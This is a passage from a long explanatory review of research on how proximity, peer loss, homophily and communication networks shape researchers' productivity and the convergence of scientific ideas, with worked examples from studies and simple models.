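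The data don't cover harm that appeared more than five years after the dismissals. The dismissals may also have freed posts and money for those who stayed, which could have hidden a loss of advice and ideas.

An earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) looked for effects among coauthors as well as within departments. The abstract of another earlier version reports that professors' productivity depended strongly on having high-quality coauthors. Professors therefore became less productive when they lost coauthors, not when they lost nearby colleagues. The published abstract doesn't mention the coauthor result, so that result deserves less weight than the finding about departments.

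Doctoral students were much more dependent on their department. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to Times Higher Education. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to estimate how the quality of a department's professors affected its students. The table shows the effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five sixths of the others.

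| Outcome for the student | Change |
|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | +6.3 |

The students whose careers suffered most had lost highly cited supervisors. These supervisors worked nearby, but they had also been guiding the students' work, unlike other professors in the department. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of good supervision than for the value of a distinguished department.

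Waldinger's explanation for the contrast is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university. A professor who loses a colleague can write to someone in another city, but a student may not know whom to ask.

### Deaths of star scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely. After a scientist's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. For someone who writes four papers a year, that is a loss of one paper every three to five years.

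The loss depended more on closeness of topic than on physical or social closeness. Azoulay and colleagues describe the people affected as an "invisible college", a scientific field whose members may be scattered over many universities. However, all the people studied had written papers with the star, so the comparison can't show whether the death harmed neighbours who had never worked with the star.

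Oettl (2011) measured scientists' helpfulness by how often other people thanked them in the acknowledgements of papers, then followed the coauthors of 149 scientists who died. When a very helpful scientist died, the quality of their coauthors' work fell, but the number of papers those coauthors published didn't.

### Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind

After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran used their departure to compare peers who worked on the same topics, peers in the same department, and coauthors.

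The emigrants were unusually productive, and people who lose productive peers may differ from those who don't. Borjas and Doran therefore used the fact that Jewish mathematicians were more likely to leave, because of Soviet antisemitism and Israel's offer of citizenship. Of the mathematicians whose surnames matched an encyclopedia of Russian Jews, 17.4% emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. A mathematician who chose a department with many Jewish colleagues in the 1980s could not have foreseen that many of them would soon leave.

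The table shows the estimated effect of losing 10% of each kind of peer. Those who stayed had published about 0.8 papers a year before 1992. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Peers lost | Change in papers per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People on the same topics | +0.056 (+7%) | −0.001 to +0.114 |
| People in the same department | +0.043 (+5%) | −0.028 to +0.115 |
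| Coauthors, on average | −0.006 (−1%) | −0.040 to +0.028 |
| Coauthors, for those with the best 5% of coauthors | −0.064 (−8%) | −0.101 to −0.027 |

Losing people who worked on the same topics apparently helped the scientists who remained. The interval in the table just includes zero, but they clearly published more papers in leading journals and were more likely to publish anything in a given year. Borjas and Doran attribute this to reduced competition. Soviet scientists often waited years for someone in a research post to retire, so each departure could free a job as well as space in journals.

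Losing department colleagues had no consistent effect, whatever the colleagues' quality. The harm was limited to people who lost very good coauthors. Their output fell even when counting only work done without the emigrants, so they lost more than joint papers. Borjas and Doran think these people also missed casual conversations in which they could have tested ideas, a spillover that came with a working relationship.

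Closeness of topic made a loss worse in *Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay and colleagues, but beneficial in the study of Soviet emigrants. These results need not conflict, because the people in *Superstar Extinction* had all written with the star, whereas most mathematicians who share a topic have never written together. The Soviet emigrants also went on publishing abroad, so people at home could still read their new results.

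### Competition for limited resources

Borjas and Doran use a simple model to explain why adding researchers can raise or lower the productivity of those already there. If the number of researchers grows by a small percentage *m*, productivity per person changes by roughly

$$(\phi - s_K)\,m$$

in the short run, while posts, computers and other resources stay fixed. Here φ is the strength of spillovers, and *s_K* is the share of output that depends on those resources. In the long run, once resources have grown by the same percentage as the number of people, the change is φ*m*.

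Suppose φ is 0.2 and *s_K* is 0.3. A 10% increase in researchers then lowers productivity by 1% at first and raises it by 2% after resources catch up. The spillover is the same in both cases, but at first the shortage of resources outweighs it. So a department may benefit from new colleagues only in the long run, and may never benefit if its budget doesn't grow.

Competition can also be intellectual. A star scientist may help close associates while discouraging others from entering the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. The star's collaborators published far less in the field afterwards, but people who hadn't worked with the star published 8.6% more. Many of these papers came from newcomers, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

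### The fading advantage of elite universities

*Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* (Kim, Morse and Zingales, 2009) estimated how much universities added to the output of their economics and finance faculty, separately from each person's individual productivity. Working at a top 25 university raised output in the 1970s, but the effect weakened in the 1980s and had disappeared by the 1990s. According to Times Higher Education, the sample included 3,262 academics, and some prominent institutions seemed to reduce their members' output of high-impact papers.

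Elite departments could still publish more than others in the 1990s because they could still hire more productive people, but working there no longer increased a researcher's output.

Kim, Morse and Zingales, in the NBER working paper *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?* (2006), attribute the decline to information technology making physical access to productive colleagues less important. This explanation depends largely on timing, and other things about academic economics changed over the same decades. Their finding that pay rose most where the benefit from colleagues fell most provides some further support. A university that makes its staff more productive can pay them less than they would otherwise demand, but it has to pay more once they can do equally well elsewhere.

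*Peer Effects in Academic Research* found a larger benefit from colleagues in economics departments. It used a natural experiment that assigned new colleagues to departments almost at random. Researchers gained from these colleagues even without writing papers with them, but only from people in the same specific field, and mostly when senior researchers helped junior ones. An average over a whole department could easily hide these gains, since most pairs of colleagues have different specialities or similar seniority.

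### Inventors in large clusters

The evidence from industry is more favourable to working near others in the same field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors. A cluster is all the inventors in one field in one city. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster in their field produced more and better patents. In computer science, the ten largest clusters contain 69% of the field's US inventors.

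The effect is modest for any one person. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019), based on an earlier version of the study, reports that a 10% larger cluster raises a top inventor's output by 0.66% a year. If the same relationship holds for bigger changes, doubling the cluster multiplies output by about

$$2^{0.066} \approx 1.05$$

or 5% more patents. Because so many inventors work in large clusters, small gains add up. Moretti's working paper estimates that if every city had the same number of inventors in each field, the country would produce 11% fewer patents a year.

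Inventors choose when to move, and may do so when offered a better-equipped laboratory. To address such problems, Moretti also based estimates on how firms spread their laboratories across cities, and the results were similar. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the decline of Kodak, the city's dominant technology firm, might have hurt inventors at other companies. But a city offers investors, suppliers and specialised lawyers as well as conversation, and losing a large employer affects all of these. Moretti's results support working in a large cluster, but they don't establish that inventors benefit from talking to their neighbours.

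These results conflict with the Soviet ones less than they seem to. By Moretti's estimate, losing 10% of a cluster would reduce each remaining inventor's output by about 0.7%. The interval for Soviet department colleagues runs from a fall of about 3.5% to a rise of about 14%, so it includes a loss of that size. Borjas and Doran's data can rule out a large benefit from department colleagues, but not one as small as Moretti estimates.

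### Start-ups in a shared office

Testing whether people learn from someone in the next room requires a setting smaller than a city. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups in a five-storey shared office between August 2014 and January 2017. The start-ups didn't choose their rooms. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* describes the assignment as random, while the paper's abstract calls it "exogenous", meaning unrelated to how likely particular firms were to learn from each other.

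The researchers measured spillovers by recording whether a start-up adopted a web technology that another start-up in the building already used. Being within 20 metres of the other start-up raised the probability of adoption by about 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Start-ups on the same floor but more than 20 metres apart were no more likely to copy each other than start-ups on different floors. This range is even shorter than in Allen's curve, which levels off within 50 metres.

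Common areas extended the range of the effect. Among start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart, NBER reports an increase of over 4 points for those with access to a common area and none for the rest. A kitchen gives people a reason to walk further, which fits the evidence from office layout studies that shared routes matter.

Roche and colleagues conclude that socialising was the main reason proximity mattered. Neighbours were more likely to attend the building's social events together, and spillovers were greatest between start-ups that socialised but were dissimilar. In NBER's summary, these start-ups were moderately dissimilar, as we would expect from Boschma's argument about shared knowledge. Start-ups surrounded by a moderate variety of firms also performed better, but only if they socialised. These findings are less certain than the effect of distance, because people chose whom to socialise with.

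The outcome also depends on information that is easy to pass on. A founder can learn the name of a useful tool in one sentence over lunch and try it that afternoon. Someone who wants advice on a research problem usually has to explain the problem first, and nobody knows whether the 20-metre limit would apply to such advice.

### The cost of training for senior engineers

Giving advice takes time. Emanuel and colleagues, who found that proximity increased feedback in code reviews, also measured how it affected the output of the senior engineers who gave most of that feedback. While the offices were open, senior engineers on single-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than seniors on teams split between buildings. (Each program is a distinct change to the company's code, and a typical engineer wrote about two a month.) When the offices closed, seniors who had lost their nearby teammates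 gained 0.58 programs a month relative to seniors on split teams. Junior engineers showed no such drop in output while the offices were open.

The opposite happened when the company brought people back for three days a week in 2023. Engineers aged 29 or over whose teammates were all in the same city wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month than those with at least one distant teammate. Younger engineers wrote about as many as before, but their code improved. They were 4.6 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months (this happened with 15% of programs overall). Engineers who were new to the company were also 2.7 points less likely to introduce serious bugs (the overall rate was 3.5%). The rate at which files were later deleted changed little for older and longer-serving engineers.

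Some of the benefit seems to have lasted. During the closures, engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were 3.1 points less likely to introduce serious bugs than those who hadn't, even though everyone now worked from home and received similar amounts of feedback. The more months they had spent on such teams, the better their code was. This suggests they had learned something, and that their colleagues hadn't just been catching their mistakes. But the company's data on code quality begin only after the offices closed, so the data can't rule out that these engineers were better from the start.

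The company didn't keep all the benefits of this training. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from single-building teams left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. The company also hired differently: more than half of its new engineers were under 29 when the offices were open, but less than a third were during the closures. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that when a company can't easily train people, it prefers to hire people other employers have trained.

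When engineers at the retailer stopped sitting near their teammates, women lost 3.7 comments per program and men lost 1.0. *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, by contrast, found that women gained much less than men did from male colleagues. Women at the retailer received more feedback from both men and women when they sat nearby, perhaps because every engineer's code had to be reviewed, whereas nobody in a university department has to comment on a colleague's draft.

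### Newcomers and established researchers

Career stage explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but older people can also be new to a field or workplace. A mathematics professor who moves into biology has a network of mathematicians and may need as much guidance as a student. At the retailer, women over 29 who had recently joined also lost feedback when they moved apart from their teammates. The effect of proximity seems to depend on how much a person still has to learn from the particular people nearby.

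Fields also differ in how much of that knowledge is available elsewhere. Economists circulate complete drafts, and a mathematician can check a published proof without meeting its author. An engineer who needs to know why a colleague wrote a function oddly may find no document that explains it. This could be why elite economics departments lost their advantage as communication improved, while software engineers with modern communication tools still learned less at a distance. Laboratory scientists may resemble engineers, because much of their skill is in handling equipment, but the 1930s physicists and chemists who lost local colleagues showed no drop in output.

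Small benefits are also easier to detect in some outcomes than in others. If a neighbour's warning saves someone a week of wasted work, that is about 2% of a year, which would be hard to detect in annual counts of papers. Such help would show up at once in a record of comments or of software that people adopted. The studies that find local benefits mostly use such records or follow newcomers, so they don't contradict the evidence that established professors publish about as much after losing their neighbours.

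For an organisation that wants to train people, the results favour seating newcomers close to experienced colleagues who work on related problems and have time to help. They give little reason to expect the experienced colleagues to produce more. If the organisation judges this by its senior members' papers in the first year, it may see only the output they lose by helping, because the benefit comes later, in the work of people who may by then have moved elsewhere. Such moves are a loss to a single employer, but not to a funder that supports the whole field.

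## Why people in shared spaces still talk to people like themselves

A newcomer who sits near experienced colleagues benefits only if they talk to each other, and people in a shared office tend to talk most to those who resemble them. Sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed decades of research and found homophily in marriages, friendships, working relationships and even among people who merely appeared together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people's networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order.

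People may associate with similar others because they prefer to, or because most of the people available to them are already similar. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, call the first "choice homophily" and the second "induced homophily". If most schoolteachers are women and most investment bankers are men, most people in both jobs will have mostly same-sex contacts at work, even if nobody considers sex when deciding whom to talk to. The distinction matters to anyone who runs an office, because it is much easier to change who is available than what people prefer.

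### How many mixed ties to expect by chance

Suppose that an office has 100 people, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. If a share *p* of the office belongs to group A, the chance that a random pair is mixed is about

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

Now suppose these 100 people have 500 ties among them. The table compares invented observations with the number of ties that random mixing would produce.

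| Invented data | Possible pairs | Ties expected by chance | Ties observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 3,160 | 319 | 370 |
| One from each group | 1,600 | 162 | 80 |
| Both from B | 190 | 19 | 50 |

Only 16% of the observed ties are between A and B, half the share expected under random mixing. Members of B have 44% of their ties with A, compared with about 81% under random mixing. Members of A have 90% of their ties with each other, but this is weaker evidence of a preference than it may seem, because random mixing alone would give them about 80%.

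Real gaps can be larger. McPherson and colleagues cite a study of American schools in which third graders had two thirds of the cross-race friendships expected by chance, and by middle school the figure was only 10%.

A shortfall of this kind also depends on where people sit, so it isn't a measure of preference. Suppose the office has two rooms of 50 people, all 20 members of B sit in one of them, and people form ties at random but only within their own room. The expected number of mixed ties then falls from 162 to 122, so the seating plan explains almost half of the shortfall. Preference might explain the rest, but so might shared projects or the arrangement of desks within the room. McPherson and colleagues likewise note that homophily above the chance level includes the effects of workplaces, clubs and other settings as well as personal choice.

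### Similarity among people who share a group

Kossinets and Watts tried to separate preference from opportunity by studying a year of email among 30,396 students, academics and staff at a large American university. They gave each pair of people a similarity score from 0 to 6, with one point for each match on gender, age, status (such as undergraduate or faculty), field, years at the university, and whether they came from the United States. They then estimated how much each point raised the odds that two people not in contact would start exchanging email.

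| Pairs compared | Odds multiplied by, per point | Six matches compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.89 | 46 times |
| Five or more steps apart in the email network | 2.02 | 68 times |
| Sharing a mutual contact | 1.26 | 4 times |
| Sharing a group or activity | 1.03 | 1.2 times |

Similarity seems to matter a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the last. People who shared a group still had plenty of dissimilar people around them, so a lack of variety doesn't explain why the effect disappeared. They apparently formed ties with whoever was there, and most of those people were like them.

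Kossinets and Watts counted two people as sharing a group if they had received at least 140 of the same mass emails in a semester. This is a rough measure, and the data didn't include race or income, which may affect people's choices more than the characteristics in the score.

Preference also influences which groups people join. Students may choose a university for the people they will meet there, and academics sometimes ask who else is going to a conference before they accept an invitation. Kossinets and Watts found that similar pairs were also more likely to acquire a mutual contact, which made a tie between them more likely. They conclude that even a modest preference for similar people can produce strong homophily when people keep meeting new contacts through the ones they chose earlier.

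### What executives did at a networking party

People can fail to meet anyone new even when they want to. For *Do people mix at mixers?*, Ingram and Morris (2007) held an 80-minute party for students in an executive business programme, most of them managers, consultants, bankers or entrepreneurs. The 92 guests wore electronic tags that recorded whom they talked to and for how long. Before the party, 95% said their main aim was some form of meeting new people, though they weren't asked to name anyone in particular.

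The average guest was already friendly with about a third of the others and had 14 conversations, split roughly evenly between friends and strangers. The guest therefore talked to about 23% of their friends (7 of about 30) and 11% of the strangers (7 of about 61). Ingram and Morris's statistical model gave a similar result, with guests about twice as likely at any moment to start talking to a friend as to a stranger, and more than three times as likely if the friendship was strong.

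On average, however, guests were no more likely to talk to people of their own sex, race, educational background or type of job, even though their existing friends tended to be like them in all these respects. Ingram and Morris suggest that friends may be alike mainly because of the settings in which people meet, and that similarity may matter more when people decide whom to keep as a friend than whom to talk to for ten minutes.

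There were exceptions. Two men were more likely to start talking if they were of the same race, and guests of both sexes were more likely to join a group if it included at least one person of their own race. These results are based on few people, since three quarters of the guests were white. The tags may also have made strangers easier to approach by giving people something to joke about.

Ingram and Morris therefore advise guests who want to meet new people to leave their friends at home. But many guests who made fewer new contacts than they had intended said they valued the chance to strengthen existing relationships, according to Columbia Business School.

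### Teachers on the same floor

Colleagues see each other for years, rather than for one evening as at a party. Over that time, proximity could make similarity less important, because two people of the same age who assume they share the same politics may discover that they don't. It could also make similarity more important, because people who already want to get to know each other will make more use of the chance.

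Reagans (2011), in *Close Encounters*, tested these possibilities by surveying teachers in five American public schools four times over 18 months. Teachers talked more often and felt closer if they were of similar age, if their classrooms were on the same floor, or if they took breaks at the same times. The strongest ties were between teachers of similar age on the same floor, so proximity increased the effect of similarity. Having a similar reputation as a teacher made no difference.

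The study was observational, so some teachers may have asked for classrooms near people they already liked. Still, it shows why a manager should track the number of mixed ties as well as their share of all ties. Each row in the invented example below covers 100 similar pairs and 100 dissimilar pairs.

| Invented data | Strong ties, similar pairs | Strong ties, dissimilar pairs | Dissimilar share of ties |
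|---|---|---|---|
| Different floors | 10 | 6 | 38% |
| Same floor | 30 | 12 | 29% |

Moving everyone to the same floor doubles the number of ties between dissimilar people, but those ties become a smaller share of all ties. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the move had made the office more divided.

Reagans also explains why age mattered in these schools. People identify more with a characteristic when it distinguishes them from the people around them. Two Americans who meet in Paris notice a shared nationality that they wouldn't notice in Chicago. Most of the teachers were women, so being a woman distinguished few of them, but their ages varied widely. By the same reasoning, researchers in a building where everyone works on the same subject may still divide by age, nationality or favourite method.

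### Coauthors of similar ethnicity

Homophily also appears in coauthorship. Freeman and Huang (2015), in *Collaborating with People Like Me*, examined more than 2.5 million papers written by US-based authors from 1985 to 2008. People of similar ethnicity wrote together more often than their proportions among authors would predict. Papers by more ethnically similar teams appeared in lower-impact journals and received fewer citations. In a working-paper version, Freeman and Huang report that this held even when they compared authors with similar publishing records.

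The excess of same-ethnicity papers doesn't establish that scientists prefer coauthors of their own ethnicity. A laboratory that recruits most of its doctoral students from one country will produce many such papers even if its members choose coauthors within it at random. A professor may also recruit from their former university because they trust its references, which would be partly a preference and partly a matter of who is available.

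The citation result is also a correlation. Ethnically similar teams may more often work on subjects of interest to one country, or have members who all come from one laboratory and know the same literature. Papers with authors in more places and with longer reference lists also received more citations, so ethnic variety may partly reflect a wider search for partners. If the search rather than the variety improves the paper, replacing one team member with someone of another ethnicity from the next office would achieve little.

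### What similarity buys

People have good reasons to talk to others like themselves. Kossinets and Watts note that similar people find it easier to judge each other, communicate and predict each other's behavior, so they can build trust faster and maintain the relationship with less effort. In research, this makes it easier to find collaborators and to work with them. For example, two people trained in the same method can discuss a result without first defining their terms.

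Shared background may be most useful when time is short. At the Harvard imaging event, which had a short deadline, sharing a room seemed to help mainly those who worked in the same clinical area. McPherson and colleagues similarly report that, in turbulent times, community organisations were most likely to cooperate with organisations whose people had similar educational backgrounds.

When people talk mostly to others like themselves, information stays within groups. In the office of 100 people, each member of B has on average four contacts in A instead of the eight expected under random mixing. If someone in A discovers that a dataset is faulty, or hears about a job, members of B have half as many chances to hear of it directly. Similar people may also overestimate how much they agree. Research that McPherson and colleagues review found that people tend to assume their friends share their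 views, when in fact they don't discuss the subjects they disagree about.

Some kinds of similarity are more useful than others. A shared technical vocabulary helps two people check a proof together, while being the same age or having attended the same university helps only by building trust. An organisation can therefore require common technical knowledge and still recruit people who differ in most other ways.

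### How a hub can become uniform before it opens

A hub's admissions can produce homophily before its members start talking to each other. Suppose that a field is 60% A and 40% B, and that a hub's ten founders all belong to A, as do 90% of their professional contacts. If each founder refers two contacts chosen at random, the 20 newcomers will include about two members of B. An open call that drew evenly from the field would bring in eight. This can happen even if the founders have no preference for A, because they can recommend only people they know. The newcomers' own referrals could then repeat the pattern.

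Referrals also have advantages. The referrer may know whether the candidate is reliable, which is hard to judge from an application, and risks their own reputation if the candidate turns out badly. An organisation that gave up referrals entirely might make worse choices.

The pool narrows further because moving is harder for some people than for others. A 25-year-old with savings and no children can move to an expensive city more easily than a 45-year-old whose partner has a job elsewhere, and someone who needs a visa may not be able to move at all. Even if a hub admits a varied group, those who accept may be similar in age, income and nationality. Hubs also attract people who would enjoy the company of those already there. If members also spend their evenings together, a candidate who doesn't like that social circle may decline an offer that makes sense professionally.

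Departures can also make a group more uniform. McPherson and colleagues cite a study of voluntary groups in which members who were less like the rest were more likely to leave. A hub could therefore admit a mixed group every year and still become more uniform, and it would miss this if it tracked only admissions.

### Using seats and admissions to mix people

If opportunity explains much of homophily, an organisation can reduce it by changing who has the chance to meet. It can set aside some places for people whom no current member knows, pay relocation costs, and assign desks instead of letting friends choose adjacent ones. Allen's advice to seat people together when they have no other reason to meet follows the same logic.

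There is reasonable evidence that this can work. At the university Kossinets and Watts studied, similarity hardly affected new ties among people who shared a group, so the choice of who shares a group may largely determine who meets. McPherson and colleagues report that even the arrangement of dormitory halls and seats in a legislature can influence who forms weak ties. People's ties with coworkers are more varied in race and religion than their other ties, but less varied in sex and education because workplaces are so divided by sex and education. At Jussieu, laboratories with little in common seemed to gain most from sharing a building. In the shared office that Roche and colleagues studied, start-ups learned most from dissimilar neighbours they socialised with.

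But a brief meeting may not be enough, since the Harvard sessions produced no extra applications from pairs in different clinical areas. The teachers in Reagans's study were near each other all year, and proximity still had the largest effect on those of similar age. An organisation that assigns seats should therefore expect more ties between dissimilar people, but fewer than random mixing would produce.

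How an office seats a small group also matters. If an office has five tables and only five members of B, placing one at each table gives everyone in A a neighbour from B but leaves each member of B without anyone similar nearby. The guests at the networking party were more willing to join a group that included someone of their own race, which suggests that seating members of B in pairs might lead to more conversation between A and B, even though fewer tables would be mixed. Nobody has tested this with researchers' desks.

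Ties between people who differ also need more support to last. Studies by Hallinan and her colleagues, reviewed by McPherson and colleagues, found that children were more likely to drop friendships with classmates of another sex or race. In one study of job searches, women got less help from male contacts than from female ones, but men who belonged to the same voluntary organisation as the woman were just as helpful. A shared project or regular seminar might likewise keep two researchers talking after one of them changes desks.

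## How close contact makes researchers' ideas converge

The economist Robert Solow expected to make his career in statistics and econometrics. Then he got an office near Paul Samuelson's at MIT, and the two began talking regularly. In a remark that Catalini quotes, Solow recalled that he couldn't help moving towards "more straight economics". Both men won Nobel Prizes, so the change seems to have turned out well, although nobody knows what Solow would have done in statistics.

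Something similar happened at Jussieu, where laboratories that came to share a building gradually cited more of the same literature. This is idea convergence, meaning growing similarity in the topics, methods and literature of people in close contact. It is useful when laboratories adopt a neighbour's better method, but harmful when ten laboratories drop their own approaches after a neighbour's early success, because nobody then finds out whether one of those approaches would have worked better. Catalini's similarity scores would rise in both cases, so they can't show which happened at Jussieu.

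Researchers who study this problem distinguish exploitation, using the best solution anyone has found so far, from exploration, looking for a better one. Contact between colleagues helps exploitation, but it may reduce exploration too much. This is difficult to observe in real laboratories, so most of the evidence comes from computer models and short experiments.

### How sharing results can mislead a group

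Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists choosing between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief from her own results and those of her contacts. Only work on the new method produces evidence about it, so if everyone wrongly returns to the old method, nobody can discover the mistake.

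In Zollman's example, four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better. C and D think it is probably better and test it, while A and B keep using the old one. Both tests happen to give a discouraging result, which has a probability of 40% if the new treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. Bayes' rule multiplies a researcher's odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6}$$

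D starts with a belief of 66%, or odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. Her own result lowers the odds to 1.29, a belief of 56%, so she would continue. C's result lowers the odds further to 0.86, a belief of 46%, so D gives up.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After the tests, if nobody shares results | After the tests, if everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
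| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

With full sharing, all four now use the old treatment, and the group has permanently abandoned the better one, even though nobody reasoned incorrectly. The chance of two discouraging results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If D had not known about C's result, she would have run another test and might have corrected the mistake.

The risk is larger over many rounds. Suppose every later test also has a 60% chance of an encouraging result and a 40% chance of a discouraging one. D gives up once the discouraging results she knows of outnumber the encouraging ones by two. The probability that she ever gives up is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, or 44%. When all four researchers share everything, they see the same evidence, so D is always the last to give up, and the group's chance of losing the treatment is the same 44% as if D, the most optimistic of them,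 worked alone.

If C and D work separately instead, C gives up as soon as discouraging results lead by one, which has a probability of 2/3. The chance that both give up is 2/3 × 4/9, or about 30%. If either continues, she eventually collects enough evidence to persuade the others when they compare notes. Separation helps here because one researcher's run of bad luck doesn't necessarily stop the other from testing the treatment. The drawback is that A and B keep giving patients the worse treatment in the meantime.

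### What Zollman's simulations found

Zollman simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. He compared a ring, in which each scientist sees only the results of the two people beside her, with a "wheel", which adds one person connected to everyone, and with a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. Scientists in the ring were the most likely to settle on the better method. Those in the complete network were the least likely to, but were by far the fastest when they did.

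The complete network did worse than the wheel even though it has no centre, so the harm doesn't depend on a famous central scientist whose bad luck misleads everyone. When Zollman tested every possible network of six people, the share of possible connections that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, with fewer connections making success more likely. Inequality in the number of contacts didn't predict success. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one connection would have split the group in two.

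The history of research on stomach ulcers resembles the model. In the early twentieth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused ulcers, and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. His stain showed the relevant bacterium poorly, but the study looked convincing, and most researchers turned to acid. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 couldn't get his results published. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it caused most ulcers.

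Someone might have corrected Palmer's study sooner if fewer people had read it. But this is a single case, and people remember it because the abandoned idea turned out to be right. When an idea is wrong, a widely read negative study saves researchers years of work, and such studies rarely become famous.

Stubbornness can protect an unpopular method too. In a version of the model that Zollman published in 2010, scientists with strong initial beliefs kept testing different methods for longer, even when everyone shared results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that disagreement is useful only for a time, and called this "transient diversity".

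### How often less contact helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that sparse networks help only in a small part of that range. In Zollman's version, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each scientist makes 1,000 attempts per round. The new method produces one extra success per round on average, while chance typically moves the total by about 16, so a scientist's results make the better method look worse in about 46% of rounds.

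If the better method succeeds 53% of the time, results are misleading in only about 3% of rounds. With six scientists, Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference between the ring and the complete network at that success rate. At 51%, the ring had an advantage of about 2 percentage points.

Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network took 20. If a round is a week, the ring took about 38 years and the complete network about five months.

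The benefit of less contact was therefore greatest when the two methods were nearly equally good, there were few researchers, and each round produced few results. A community can estimate its size but can't know in advance how close the two methods are, since that is what it is trying to find out. Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Complete networks do better if scientists sometimes try the method they consider worse, or if some members try to push the group towards a favoured answer.

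Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against cutting contact, which is unnecessary when a community has plenty of data and would deprive researchers of results they need when data is scarce. They recommend instead changing the rule that everybody always uses the method that looks best today.

The example of the four medical researchers shows why this can work better. Suppose C and D each commit to testing the new treatment for ten rounds, whatever the results, while everyone shares their data. A and B wait until the ten rounds are over, and then all four decide as before. The chance that the group ever abandons the treatment falls from 44% to about 24%, below the 30% chance if they worked apart. However, C and D would also test the treatment for ten rounds if it were worse, and real researchers may be reluctant to do that without a grant or a supervisor who protects them.

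### Harder searches and contrary experiments

Researchers usually have more than two methods to choose from. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, modelled a search through about a million possible solutions, each a string of 20 ones and zeros. How much each digit contributes to a solution's quality depends on several other digits. A small change to a good solution often makes it worse, even when a much better solution exists elsewhere. The usual picture is a landscape with many hills, where a climber who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low one.

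In each round, a person in the model copies the best solution among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise they try changing one digit and keep the change if it helps. When everyone can see everyone else's solution, the best early one spreads within a round or two and the group's average score rises quickly, but everyone is then refining the same solution. In a network where solutions spread slowly, people work on different ones for longer, and someone is more likely to find a much better one before the group converges. Well-connected groups therefore did better at first and worse in the long run.

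People in an experiment did not behave this way. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Participants could see where their contacts had drilled and what those contacts had found. Groups earned more on average in efficient networks, where information reaches everyone in few steps. However, *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports that Mason and Watts found no significant difference in the chance of finding the best solution.

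The experiment also varied only how contacts were arranged. Every player had three contacts in every network, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when people go from two contacts to fifteen. The game lasted 15 rounds, so it may have ended before the advantage of a slower network could appear. Mason and Watts wrote that efficient networks "perform unambiguously better", but *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the field, lists the study among experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped.

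A later experiment with more realistic work supports Lazer and Friedman. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted only solutions that beat their own, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, so the result may not apply to groups that learn from each other in other ways.

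### Copying an answer or asking for help

How people use their contacts seems to explain part of the disagreement. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, obtained both results by changing the rule people followed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the solution most of their contacts use, while less connected groups do better when members copy whoever has the best result. Following the majority is slower because a lucky early success can spread to everyone only after several people have adopted it.

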